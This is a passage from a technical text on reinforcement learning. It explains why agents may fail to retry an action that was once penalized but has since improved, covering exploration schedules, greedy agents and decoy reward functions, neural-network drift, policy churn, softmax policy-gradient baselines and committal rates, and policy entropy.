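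Singh and colleagues also give a softmax schedule that meets the condition. The temperature on the n-th visit to a state is the largest estimated gap in that state divided by ln n. With two actions, the chance of taking the worse-rated one is 1/(1 + n), however large the gap. The running example needs about 1.8 million visits under this schedule, far fewer than with ε = 1/t, because the chance of a retrial on each visit is about twice as high, which roughly halves the logarithm of the waiting time.

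According to Singh and colleagues, decaying exploration lets the agent's actions become optimal but slows its ability to adapt, while persistent exploration preserves that ability but keeps producing suboptimal actions. They also point out that if exploration persists while step sizes shrink to zero, the agent keeps exploring but can learn almost nothing from it. For example, an agent that uses a plain average and received −1 from A 100 times before A improved needs 301 retrials to prefer it. With ε = 0.1, that takes about 6,000 visits, compared with 280 at a constant step size of 0.1.

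Explicit convergence rates for agents whose policy changes as they learn came much later. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (Nanda and Chen, 2025) gave the first such analysis of Q-learning under minimal assumptions about the environment. The agent acts uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise uses softmax, so every action always has a probability of at least ε divided by the number of actions. Apart from logarithmic factors, halving the error in the estimates takes about four times as many steps. The rate is the same for an agent that learns from a fixed exploratory policy, but the bound for the changing policy worsens faster as exploration decreases. Nanda and Chen knew of no comparable analysis for plain ε-greedy selection, the rule practitioners use most.

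### Agents that never explore

A purely greedy agent never retries A in the running example. But greedy agents have had notable successes. Singh and colleagues list a world-class backgammon program and systems that control elevators and schedule space shuttle work. A designer therefore needs to know when an agent can safely choose greedily.

The usual example of failure is like the three-round example of Nie and colleagues, with rewards of 0 or 1, but has no time limit. If the better action yields 0 on its first trial and the worse action yields 1, the worse action's average can never fall to 0, so the agent never returns to the better action. If the true averages are 0.6 and 0.5, this happens with probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%.

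More initial trials reduce the risk but don't remove it. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that an agent can abandon the best action forever after any fixed amount of initial exploration. In the proof, the best action gives a reward of 0 in every initial trial, and another action gives 1 in each of its initial trials. With ten trials of each action and the same averages as before, the chance of this happening is only about one in ten million. But less extreme bad luck can have the same effect. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), earlier work proved that failures remain substantially likely with many initial samples and also occur in agents with modest optimism or pessimism.

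Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when greedy choice fails if the agent knows something about how the rewards of different actions are related. Their agent starts with a finite list of possible reward functions, including the true one, that each assign an average reward to every action. After each reward, the agent finds the function with the smallest squared error on all its data and takes the action with the highest average reward under that function.

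A decoy is another function on the list that can trap such an agent. It gives the highest value to a suboptimal action, and the value it gives that action is the correct average reward. In the running example, the true function gives A +1 and B 0.5. A function that gives A −1 and B 0.5 is a decoy, because it makes B the best action and gives the correct average reward for B. The agent can keep taking B indefinitely without finding any evidence against the decoy.

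Slivkins and colleagues call a problem self-identifiable if knowing the exact average reward of any inferior action is enough to show that it is inferior. Equivalently, the problem has no decoy, which is a function on the list that gives an inferior action its true average reward but still ranks that action best.

Their main theorem states that greedy choice succeeds if and only if no decoy exists. Success here means that the average reward lost per choice goes to zero, whatever data the agent started with. If there is no decoy, the expected total loss after t choices is at most:

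T₀ + (K/Γ)² × O(log t)

K is the number of actions and T₀ is the number of initial trials. Γ is the smallest nonzero difference between the true average reward of any action and the value that another function on the list gives it. The O notation hides a constant factor. If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one trial of each action, the probability p that it takes the decoy's best action forever satisfies:

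p ≥ e^−O(K/Γ²)

In this formula, Γ measures how far the decoy is from the other functions on the list. The expected loss then grows in proportion to time, at a rate of at least p times the true gap between the best action and the decoy's action.

The proof of success uses the fact that if an agent takes an inferior action often enough, it learns the action's average reward accurately. Any function that predicts that average incorrectly then fits the data worse than the true function does, so the agent must be using a function that predicts it correctly. Without a decoy, every such function predicts a higher average reward for some other action, so the agent stops taking the inferior one.

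Slivkins and colleagues prove failure by combining two chance events. In the first, the initial rewards of all the other actions fall close to the decoy's values. In the second, the running average reward of the decoy's own action stays close to its true value forever. When both occur, the decoy is always the best fit. The events are independent because they concern different actions, and each has a positive probability.

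The general lower bound can be extremely small, as Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge, but the actual risk may be large in a small problem. Suppose A's rewards are normally distributed around +1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent chooses between only the true function and the decoy from the running example. It selects the decoy whenever the rewards it has seen from A sum to less than zero. This happens after the first trial for about 16% of agents and later for another 4%, so about 20% end up taking B forever.

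The same result covers tasks with several steps, where a decoy has to predict the correct distribution of everything the agent observes, including rewards, while the agent follows the decoy's best policy. For example, an agent that always takes the same route through a building may model that route perfectly and still be completely wrong about a blocked corridor it no longer enters.

A small chance of permanent failure can still be acceptable over a limited period. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, studied greedy agents that add imaginary successes and trials to each action's record. If the agent adds two imaginary trials, both successes, a better action that gave a reward of 0 on its only real trial scores 2/3 instead of 0. The score of a worse action with a true average of 0.5 will eventually fall below 2/3, typically after about eight trials,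 and the agent then returns to the better action.

Zhou and colleagues split the expected loss into the loss from learning at the start and the loss from settling on a worse action. The second is the number of choices times the probability of settling on that action times the gap in true value. Adding more imaginary results makes this probability fall exponentially but prolongs the initial learning. For example, an agent with a 1% chance of settling on the worse of two actions that differ by 0.5 loses an expected 5 points over 1,000 choices. An agent that keeps exploring with ε = 0.1 loses 25 points even if it already knows which action is better. In their simulations, well-tuned agents that used imaginary results matched or outperformed leading exploration methods. A low average loss does not help the operator of one of the 1% of agents that are stuck, so an auditor of a single agent should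 still check the abandoned action.

### When other actions supply the evidence

An agent can correct its estimate of A without retrying it if it can infer A's average reward from the rewards of other actions. Suppose the agent knows that the average rewards of A and B always sum to 1.5. After learning that B's average reward is 0.5, it can work out that A's is 1. There is no decoy in this case, and a greedy agent will switch to A.

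Such knowledge has to remain true when the environment changes. Before A improved, the rewards of A and B added up to −0.5. An agent that had learned this total from experience would keep inferring that A's reward is −1, and B's steady rewards would make it more confident in this inference.

Knowing the general form of the rewards is often not enough for an agent to correct its undervaluation of an action. Slivkins and colleagues show this for linear rewards, where each action is a list of features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Suppose there are two features, each set to +1 or −1, and the true weights are 0.5 and 0.25. The best action sets both features to +1 and has an average reward of 0.75. The action that sets them to +1 and −1 has an average reward of 0.25. An agent that believes the weights are 0.125 and −0.125 predicts this 0.25 correctly but thinks it is the best reward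 available. The agent cannot discover the mistake, because one observed average is not enough to determine two weights.

Decoys have been found for almost all problems of this type. The same holds when rewards follow a polynomial, and when the agent knows only that similar actions have similar rewards.

An agent is more likely to correct its estimate of an undervalued action when it acts in varied situations and its knowledge is precise enough to carry over between them. If the features of each action vary enough from one situation to the next, even an inferior policy generates enough different equations to determine all the weights, and the agent learns how much reward every action would bring, including those it avoids. For instance, a delivery robot that carries many different loads along one corridor could learn how weight and distance affect its battery, and use this to predict how much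 battery power it would need for another corridor.

Learning about an avoided action from other actions fails when the avoided action's reward depends on something that affects no other action. Slivkins and colleagues construct a case in which only one action has a certain feature, whose true weight is +1. A function that gives the feature a weight of −1 and is otherwise correct is a decoy. The robot's data on battery use would not help it find out whether the builders have left the other corridor, because their presence affects only that corridor.

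An auditor can apply the same test by asking whether A could have improved without changing anything the agent now observes. If so, the agent can't discover the improvement through more experience with B, and it needs to try A again or get information from elsewhere.

### Drift in neural networks

The waiting times above assume that A's estimate stays the same between retrials. This is true of an agent that stores each value in a separate table entry, but not of a neural network, where estimates share parameters.

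Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give an approximate formula for the change in an estimate that the agent is not currently training:

change ≈ α × k × δ

Here δ is the error in the estimate that the agent is training, and α is the step size. The overlap k measures how much the two estimates depend on the same parameters in the same way. It is the dot product of their gradients, which list how much each estimate would change if each parameter changed slightly. If the agent stores its estimates in a table, the overlap is zero, so the estimate of A cannot change until the agent retries A.

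Drift can bring an agent back to an avoided action. Suppose the agent's estimates for A in two different rooms share a number u, like the two estimates in the earlier example of generalization. The estimate starts at −1 in the first room and 0 in the second. The agent then learns that A's reward in the second room is 3.2, which raises u by 1.6 and the first room's estimate to 0.6. This is above B's estimate of 0.5, so the agent will try A again in the first room.

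The accidental retrial lets the agent correct its estimate if A has improved, but if A is still harmful, drift has erased an accurate low estimate. Drift can also lower the estimate further, so that the agent avoids A for longer. An auditor can detect drift by comparing A's estimate across saved versions of the agent from a period when it never took A. Any change must then have come from updates for other actions or states.

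### Forgetting real dangers

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) showed that forgetting can make deep Q-networks (DQNs), which use a neural network to estimate action values, repeat disastrous mistakes. An agent that has learned to avoid a disaster collects almost no new examples of it. The old examples become a tiny share of the training data, or disappear when the agent discards old experience. Further updates can then raise the value of the dangerous actions again.

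The simplest test was a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right and moves a small step left or right each turn, with some random noise. The reward is the player's height, but a player who goes too far right falls off. The solution is simply to move left above a certain height and right below it. A DQN quickly learned to avoid falling, but after more training it always moved right. In Cart-Pole, a standard test in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN kept failing at a constant rate throughout training.

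Lipton and colleagues proposed a remedy called intrinsic fear, in which a second network predicts how likely a disaster is within a set number of steps. This network trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, and the dangerous ones are kept permanently. The agent multiplies the predicted probability by a constant and subtracts the result from the value it is learning. On the hill, the constant was 40 and the highest possible reward per turn was 1, so a predicted risk of 2.5% canceled that reward. All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Training the ordinary DQN more often on past disasters did not improve its results.

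The warning has to come early enough for the agent to avoid the danger. In Cart-Pole, some agents whose fear network detected danger only five steps ahead still failed, because by then they could no longer keep the pole from falling. Lipton and colleagues used 20 steps instead. In the Atari game Seaquest, intrinsic fear raised the score but left the rate of disasters about the same.

A permanent memory of danger also makes undervaluation more persistent. If a danger ends, the fear network still trains on the old disasters, so the agent avoids the area and doesn't find out that it is now safe. Lipton and colleagues proved that the average reward lost per step is at most the constant multiplied by the share of time that the best policy spends in danger zones. This limit is useful if the best policy rarely enters them. But if the hazard has gone and the best policy would now spend half its time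 in the area, a constant of 40 gives a limit of 20 per step, which guarantees nothing because the theorem's rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### Policy churn

Even if a deep network has not forgotten a disaster, the action it rates highest may change frequently. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured this on 15 Atari games in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*. In a typical DQN agent, a single update changed the highest-rated action in about 10% of all states. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Over 10 million updates, the measured rate amounts to a million changes per state on average.

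Churn continued late in training, at about 5% of states per update, even after performance had stopped improving. Schaul and colleagues attribute it mainly to noisy updates in a deep network, where every update can affect all states and actions. When they switched from deep learning to a linear model partway through training, churn fell sharply. Churn also occurred in R2D2, an agent with a different network and training method, at about 6% of states per update.

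Churn can provide exploration that the designer did not plan. On many of the games, the agent learned well with ε = 0 after a short initial phase. Schaul and colleagues then reduced churn in the agent's behavior by having it act on an older copy of its network, which they refreshed only every 120,000 frames. With ε at zero and churn reduced, performance collapsed in most games.

As Schaul and colleagues point out, churn probably favors actions whose estimates are already close to the best. An agent therefore will not necessarily retry a penalized action in 10% of states. Churn decreased substantially when they used a learning method that widens the estimated gaps between actions. In the running example the estimated gap is 1.5, so small fluctuations will not give A the highest estimate. Churn may help an agent reconsider an action it rates slightly too low, but it is an unreliable way to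 correct a severe penalty.

Later work has treated churn mainly as a problem to reduce. Tang and Berseth found that changes in the value estimates and changes in the policy can reinforce each other. At each update, their method, CHAIN, penalizes the network for changing its outputs on a separate batch of past experience. It reduced churn and improved DQN-type agents in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. It also improved most results for several other kinds of agent, including some that learn offline. With PPO, a policy-gradient method, and a network four times the usual width, CHAIN raised the average score on a simulated four-legged walking task from about 3,000 to 4,900.

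This is consistent with the benefit of churn that Schaul and colleagues found. Their agents collapsed when they had neither churn nor deliberate exploration, whereas Tang and Berseth added CHAIN to standard DQN code without changing its other settings, so their agents still explored deliberately. A designer who reduces churn should check how much deliberate exploration remains. If ε is 0.01 and there are 18 actions, as in some Atari games, random choice selects a given action once in 1,800 visits on average, and 14 retrials take about 25,000 visits.

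## Whether a policy-gradient agent will recover the action

A policy-gradient agent adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly and may not estimate the value of action A. In that case, undervaluing A after a penalty means giving it a low probability. Many such agents also have a critic, but it often estimates only the total reward expected from a state, not the value of A separately. An auditor can use A's probability in place of a Q-value.

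The agent draws each action at random from its policy, so it can retry A as long as A's probability is above zero. But choosing another action can lower that probability further. Recovery depends on how fast A's probability falls between retries and how much each retry raises it.

### The softmax update

The standard agent keeps a number θ for each action, called a preference, and converts the preferences into probabilities with the softmax function:

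π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(b))

The sum runs over all actions b. After taking an action and receiving a reward r, the agent adds η(1 − π)r to that action's preference, where π is the action's probability and η is the learning rate. It subtracts ηπr from the preference of every other action, where π is now that other action's probability.

Suppose there are two actions and A has probability p. The agent takes A with probability p, which raises A's preference by η(1 − p) times A's reward. It takes B with probability 1 − p, which lowers A's preference by ηp times B's reward. The average change in A's preference is therefore:

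ηp(1 − p)(reward of A − reward of B)

With more actions, the average change is ηp times the difference between A's reward and the average reward under the current policy, as Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) set out in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*. In both cases, the change is proportional to A's probability. In the running example, the change is 0.125η when A's probability is 50% and 0.005η when it is 1%.

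### How long recovery takes

The log-odds of A are z = log(p/(1 − p)), which with two actions equals A's preference minus B's. On average, B's preference falls by as much as A's rises, so z changes by an average of 2ηΔp(1 − p) per step, where Δ is the true gap between the actions, here 0.5. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) derives the same rate for a continuous-time version of the algorithm.

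The recovery time follows if z is treated as changing smoothly. Since 1/[p(1 − p)] equals 2 + e^z + e^−z, the time t needed to go from log-odds of −L to zero, where A and B are equally likely, satisfies:

2ηΔt = ∫ (2 + e^z + e^−z) dz = e^L − e^−L + 2L

The term e^−L is tiny when A is rare, which leaves:

t ≈ (e^L + 2L) / (2ηΔ)

The table applies this to the running example with η = 0.1.

| A's probability at first | Odds against A | Steps until 50% | Retrials of A on the way |
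|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 130 | 31 |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 1,100 | 56 |
| 0.1% | 999 to 1 | 10,100 | 79 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 to 1 | 100,000 | 102 |

The number of retrials grows slowly, but they become so rare that the wait grows in proportion to the odds against A. In the second row, A's probability takes nearly half of the 1,100 steps to rise from 1% to 2%. The formula follows the average update, and an agent that samples its actions at random waits about a fifth longer on average.

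The same equation describes the original fall in A's probability. Suppose both actions start at 50% and A's reward is −1 for T steps. The true gap against A during those steps is 1.5, three times the later gap in its favor, so A needs 3T steps to return to 50%, or about 3,000 steps after a penalty that lasted 1,000.

If the learning rate η changes during training, its sum over the remaining steps must reach (e^L + 2L)/(2Δ) for the agent to recover. That is about 108 for an agent that takes A 1% of the time and 1,013 for one that takes it 0.1% of the time. If η falls steadily from 0.1 to zero over the last 10,000 steps, the sum is 500, which is enough for the first agent to recover but not the second.

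### Baselines

Most implementations subtract a number called a baseline from each reward before the update. This leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action the agent has just taken. Designers usually add a baseline to reduce the variance of the updates, but Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that it can also determine which action the agent settles on.

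If the reward is above the baseline, the update makes the agent more likely to repeat the action. A low baseline therefore makes the agent more likely to repeat almost anything it does, which Chung and colleagues call committal behavior. With a high baseline, most updates make the agent less likely to repeat the action it just took. This non-committal behavior keeps the policy random for longer.

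The next table shows the effect on the running example when A has a probability of 1% and η is 0.1.

| Baseline | Change in A's log-odds after taking B | Change after taking A | Chance of no retrial in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.003 | +0.396 | 1% |
| 0 | −0.001 | +0.198 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.099 | 0.004% |
| 0.75 | +0.0005 | +0.050 | 0.0001% |

The average change per step is about +0.001 in every row. With a baseline of −1, A's probability falls slightly at almost every step and jumps when the agent tries A. With a baseline of 0.75, even choosing B makes A more likely.

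These differences matter much more under the natural policy gradient, a faster method that rescales each update. For a softmax policy, it divides the reward (minus any baseline) by the probability of the action taken, then adds η times the result to that action's preference. In the running example with no baseline, each choice of B multiplies the odds against A by about 1.05. A's probability shrinks so quickly that about 81% of agents starting at 1% never try A again. With a baseline of −1, the share is about 93%. The remaining agents recover almost immediately once they try A, because a single reward of +1 at a probability of 1% raises A's log-odds by 10.

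Chung and colleagues demonstrated such failures in a task with two actions, one that always gave a reward of 1 and one that always gave 0. They ran a natural-gradient agent with a baseline of −1 for 200 steps, 100 times at each of three learning rates. The agent settled on the worse action in 5% of runs at the lowest rate, 14% at the middle rate and 22% at the highest.

A baseline between 0 and 1 solves this problem, because both possible updates then favor the better action. The baseline with the lowest variance also lies in this range, but variance alone does not explain the two-action failures. Chung and colleagues showed this by shifting the lowest-variance baseline up or down by the same amount, which gives two baselines with equal variance. When the shift is larger than 1, only the downward shift can trap the agent on the worse action.

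With three actions, even the lowest-variance baseline can fail. In this experiment the actions gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the best one started with a probability of only 0.6%, much like a penalized action that has since improved. With that baseline, some of the 15 runs settled on the second-best action. The baseline can lie below 0.7, and then each time the agent chooses the second-best action, it becomes more likely to choose that action again. None of the runs failed when the baseline was 0.5 higher, although the variance was larger. Chung and colleagues proved that a baseline between the best and second-best rewards leads the agent to the best action with probability 1.

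Such a baseline requires knowledge that the agent usually lacks. Designers more often use the average reward under the current policy, which a critic can estimate. This baseline also succeeded in all 15 runs, though recovery could be slow.

Chung and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a four-room grid with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, the best one in the farthest room. Agents with low baselines lost their randomness sooner and tended to get stuck. With the baseline shifted down by 1, they ended up reaching no goal. Agents with higher baselines earned more, but stayed too random to follow the best route consistently.

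### Guaranteeing enough samples

An agent whose updates determine which action it samples next can reinforce its own mistakes. Chung and colleagues prevented this by having the agent sample from a second policy that gives every action a minimum probability. The agent divides each reward by the second policy's probability of choosing the sampled action, so rarely sampled actions get larger updates.

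Let εₜ be the minimum sampling probability at step t. If t × εₜ² grows without limit, the natural-gradient agent converges in probability to the best action with any bounded baseline. The proof assumes bounded rewards and a single best action. A constant minimum meets the condition, as does one that shrinks like t^−0.4. A minimum of 1/t does not, although exploration at that rate was enough for Sarsa's convergence theorem.

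In the running example, a minimum probability of 5% for each action would let a natural-gradient agent with η = 0.1 recover quickly. A's log-odds would rise by an average of 0.05 per step, however rarely the agent's own policy chose A. The policy's probability of choosing A would go from 1% to 50% in about 92 steps. But the agent would have to keep taking A at least 5% of the time, even if the penalty were still in force.

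### The committal rate

Mei and colleagues explained why the natural gradient can fail for good while the plain softmax update cannot. They asked how quickly an agent's policy would become certain of an action if the agent happened to take that action at every step. If the combined probability of all other actions shrinks like 1/t^α, the committal rate is α. Formally, for an action a it is:

κ(a) = sup {α ≥ 0 : lim sup t^α [1 − πₜ(a)] < ∞}

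Their main theorem states that an agent is certain to reach the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. As with decaying exploration in value-based agents, this is because the series 1/t^α has a finite sum for any α above 1, so the retrials can stop.

The plain softmax update has a committal rate of exactly 1. In the running example with η = 0.1 and no baseline, each choice of B adds about 0.1 to the odds against A. After t such choices, A's probability is about 1/(100 + 0.1t). These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the agent will eventually try A again. Under the natural gradient, the odds grow exponentially, the probabilities sum to only about 0.21, and the committal rate is infinite. The committal rate is also infinite for another accelerated method, which divides the gradient by its length so that the agent still takes large steps where the gradient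 is small.

Both accelerated methods are better than the plain update if the agent knows every action's reward exactly. The reward lost per choice shrinks exponentially with the accelerated methods and as 1/t with the plain update. The plain update is better when the agent has to learn from the actions it samples, because a large step in the wrong direction can stop the agent from sampling the actions that would correct its mistake.

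Mei and colleagues proved that an algorithm in a broad class can be certain to reach the best action or have some chance of converging faster than 1/t, but not both. The result covers algorithms that commit equally fast to the best action and to at least one worse action, and that never become less likely to choose the best action after taking it.

A low committal rate does not guarantee success. An agent that never updates its policy has a rate of zero and learns nothing. A natural-gradient agent whose baseline exceeds every reward also has a rate of zero, but it lowers the probability of whichever action it just took and never settles on one. This limits the use of a high baseline as a remedy. A baseline of 0.75 helps the agent return to A if A now gives a reward of +1, but if A still gives −1, the baseline exceeds both actions' rewards and prevents the agent from settling on either action.

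An agent can avoid the trade-off with a baseline between the best and second-best rewards, because it then commits quickly to the best action and not at all to the others. But setting this baseline requires already knowing roughly how much reward the best action gives.

Mei and colleagues assumed that each action always gives the same positive reward. Actions A and B now meet this assumption, but many real tasks do not, and the researchers did not settle which of their conclusions extend to noisy rewards. The failures they proved are still informative because they occur even without bad luck in the rewards.

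The paper also uses the theory to explain why training the same algorithm with different random seeds can give very different results. TRPO and PPO, two widely used policy-gradient methods, build on the natural gradient. The paper's explanation is plausible, but the theorems do not cover the limits PPO places on each update, and Mei and colleagues list such techniques as an open question.

One recommendation is to train several agents in parallel and keep the best. If each run independently has a 22% chance of failing, as in the worst case of the two-action experiment, the chance that four runs all fail is only about 0.2%. Training copies of an agent that already avoids A helps much less. If each copy has an 81% chance of never retrying A, it takes more than 20 copies to reduce the chance of them all failing to below 1%.

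### Convergence at any constant learning rate

With a committal rate of 1, the plain softmax update can find the best action, but the rate alone does not prove that it will. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves convergence with noisy rewards and a small constant learning rate. The learning rate doesn't have to shrink because the noise in the updates fades as the policy becomes certain. For two actions with rewards between −1 and 1 and a true gap of 0.5, the paper's learning rate is about 0.0022. At that rate, the recovery from 1% in the running example takes about 49,000 steps instead of 1,100.

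*Small steps no more* (2024) removed the limit on the learning rate by proving that the plain softmax update converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate and from any starting preferences. The theorem therefore applies to an agent that starts out avoiding A because of an old penalty, if rewards stay the same from then on.

The proof first shows that the agent takes both actions infinitely often. Suppose instead that from some point on it took only B. The probabilities of A would then have a finite sum, by the extended Borel–Cantelli lemma used for decaying exploration. Each update to either preference would be proportional to A's probability, so the total change in both preferences would also be finite. But A's probability would then stay above some positive number, so the sum of its probabilities would be infinite, which is a contradiction.

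The next step is to separate the change in each preference into its expected part and random noise. The expected part always favors the better action, and its running total grows without limit. The accumulated noise grows more slowly, so the better action's probability approaches 1.

With more than two actions, the proof must rule out an agent that alternates forever between two inferior ones. The average reward under such an agent's policy would eventually stay above that of the worse of the two, so the worse action's preference would stop growing. The best action's preference would stay finite because the agent had almost stopped taking it. The ratio of the worse action's probability to the best action's would therefore remain bounded, but it would have to grow without limit for the agent to take the worse action infinitely often and the best only finitely often. The agent must therefore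 take the best action infinitely often, and the proof then eliminates the inferior actions one by one, starting with the worst.

The proof assumes that no two actions have the same average reward, though the paper conjectures that the result holds without this assumption. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) covers the case where several actions tie for best, but only with a very small learning rate.

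### Why certain recovery can still take too long

The theorem guarantees that the agent will recover eventually, but gives no useful limit on when. If the agent in the running example starts at odds of 99 to 1 against A and uses no baseline, the chance that it takes B for the next n steps without interruption is about:

[99 / (99 + ηn)]^(1/η)

This goes to zero for every η, as the theorem predicts. With η = 0.1, it is below 0.1% after 1,000 steps. But after a million steps, it is 0.01% with η = 1, about 11% with η = 5 and about 54% with η = 20. A higher learning rate makes each retrial more effective, but it also makes each choice of B reduce A's probability more. Beyond a certain point, the second effect is larger.

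Simulations in *Small steps no more* show the same problem. The task had four actions with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and all actions were equally likely at first. With learning rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs approached the best action quickly. After a million steps, one of the ten runs with a rate of 100 was still stuck near an inferior action, as were three of the ten with a rate of 1,000. The successful runs at these high rates ended closer to the best possible reward than those at the lower rates.

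*Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) finds the learning rate above which the risk of failure becomes serious. With two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, this threshold is close to the true gap Δ. The expected total loss grows only logarithmically with time below the threshold, but above it the loss grows like a power of time on some tasks, because the share of runs still failing shrinks too slowly.

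The test used two actions that paid +1 or −1 at random, with average rewards of 0.1 and 0. The table shows the share of 10,000 runs in which the agent lost more reward than it would lose on average by choosing at random.

| Steps | η = Δ/2 | η = Δ | η = 2Δ | η = 5Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 5.4% | 17.6% |
| 20,000 | 0.06% | 0.5% | 3.6% | 15.5% |

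In the last column, quadrupling the training time fixed only about a fifth of the failed runs. In a second test, with ten actions, Baudry and colleagues also found that in most runs the agent either clearly succeeded or neglected the best action throughout. An average over many runs can therefore look acceptable while a substantial minority are stuck.

These runs began with both actions equally likely, so an agent could fail only after becoming trapped. An agent with an old penalty is already trapped at the start. In the 2023 paper, Mei, Zhong and colleagues proved that such an agent can make almost no progress for a time inversely proportional to the best action's starting probability, as in the recovery formula. They also ran tests with ten actions in which the best one started at 3% or 2%, and in both cases the agent improved little for long periods.

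In those tests, using the average past reward as a baseline unexpectedly slowed recovery. Their explanation is that this baseline was close to the reward of the inferior action the agent usually took, so each retrial of the best action raised its preference by less. This explanation is incomplete, because the baseline also reduces the loss of preference between retrials and leaves the average update unchanged. The slowdown must therefore come from random variation in the updates around that average. A standard baseline may not speed up recovery.

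### More than two actions

A third action can make A harder to recover even when A is the best of the three. Suppose A gives a reward of 1 and has a probability of 1%, B gives 0.5 and has 49%, and a new action C gives −1 and has 50%. The average reward is −0.245, so A and B are both better than average and the agent's preference for each increases. But each increase is proportional to the action's probability, and B's is about 29 times as large as A's. By the time the agent has mostly stopped choosing C, A's probability has dropped to about 0.2%, and recovering from there takes more than four times as long as from 1%.

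Lattimore's continuous-time analysis shows how severe this can become. In his example, the two best actions are almost equally good, and all the others are much worse. While the agent is abandoning the bad actions, it settles on one of the two good ones more or less at random, and the probability of choosing that action approaches 1. If it is the slightly worse of the two, the agent has to recover the best action from a very low probability. To avoid this, the learning rate has to be about as small as the square of the true gap between the two best actions. For a gap of 0.01, that is around 0.0001.

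In *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, Jia and Ouyang (2026) use the same continuous-time model and prove that the total loss grows only logarithmically if the learning rate is below a threshold proportional to the smallest true gap divided by the number of actions. They also prove convergence at any constant learning rate. But their upper bound on the loss includes a constant that at least doubles with each additional action. The results are compatible with Lattimore's less favorable example, which has enough actions for this constant to exceed the total loss possible in the time available. An agent with dozens of actions can satisfy the condition on the learning rate and still neglect the best action for as long as it runs.

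### Actions that share features

The convergence results so far all assume that each action has its own preference. Large agents instead calculate preferences from shared parameters, which may make recovery impossible. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studies the simplest case, in which each preference is a weighted sum of the action's features. It proves convergence at any constant learning rate if the features meet certain conditions. One is that some weighted sum of the features ranks the actions in the same order as their true rewards, though it doesn't have to predict the rewards themselves.

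Two of their examples each have four actions, with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and differ only in which features belong to the second and third actions. In one, the agent reaches the best action from any starting point, but in the other it can get stuck on the action with a reward of 8, at any learning rate and even if it knows all the rewards exactly. The features predict the rewards about equally badly in both examples, so we can't tell from the prediction error which agent can get stuck.

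An agent whose features were safe under the original rewards can get stuck when the rewards change. Suppose a robot can move slowly (action A), at medium speed (action C) or fast (action B), and its preference for each speed is a single weight w times a feature with value 1, 2 or 3, respectively. At first the rewards are −1, 0 and 0.5, so the order of the features matches the order of the rewards. The robot learns a positive w and mostly moves fast. Then the reward for slow movement rises to +1. Medium speed is now the worst choice, but no value of w can rank it below both of the others.

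If w is 2.25, the probabilities of slow, medium and fast movement are about 1%, 9.5% and 90%. Slow movement earns more reward, so trying it lowers w. But the robot takes medium speed far more often, and because medium speed earns less than fast movement, those steps raise w by more overall. The average change in w is +0.03η per step, so slow movement becomes even less likely. The robot occasionally retries slow movement and receives +1, but it can't favor slow movement without also favoring medium speed.

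An auditor can detect this trap by comparing saved versions of the agent. If forced trials show that A is the best action but the agent's probability of choosing it keeps falling on average across many runs, more training with the same features is unlikely to help. The designer needs to give A a feature of its own, so that the agent's preference for A can rise without raising its preferences for worse actions.

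## Detecting and slowing the loss of policy entropy

A policy-gradient agent retries a penalized action only by chance, so how likely it is to correct a mistake depends on how random its policy still is. Policy entropy measures this randomness, so designers log it during training and use several methods to stop it from falling too early.

### What policy entropy measures

The entropy of a policy in a given state is:

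H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

The sum runs over all actions. If the agent chooses A and B equally often, H is 0.693. It falls to 0.325 when the split is 90% to 10%, to 0.056 at 99% to 1%, and to zero when the agent always takes the same action. The exponential of H gives an effective number of actions, which is 2 for an even split and 1.06 for a split of 99% to 1%.

Reward maximization lowers entropy because a policy's expected reward is the average of its actions' rewards, weighted by their probabilities. Any probability on a worse action lowers the average, so if one action is best, the policy that maximizes expected reward has zero entropy.

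Entropy need not fall at every step, however. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, use an approximation for softmax policies:

change in H ≈ −Cov(ln π(a), change in θ(a))

Here θ(a) is the agent's preference for action a, and Cov is the covariance across actions, weighted by their probabilities. Entropy falls when the agent's preference for likely actions increases and rises when its preference for unlikely ones does. In the running example, entropy falls while A's reward is −1. After A improves, entropy rises from 0.056 to 0.693 as A's probability recovers from 1% to 50%, then falls again as the agent settles on A.

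Entropy alone does not show whether the agent has settled on the right action. It is 0.056 both for an agent that takes A 1% of the time and for one that takes A 99% of the time. An auditor who sees a low value can conclude only that the agent would be slow to correct a mistake if it had made one.

### What an entropy bonus protects

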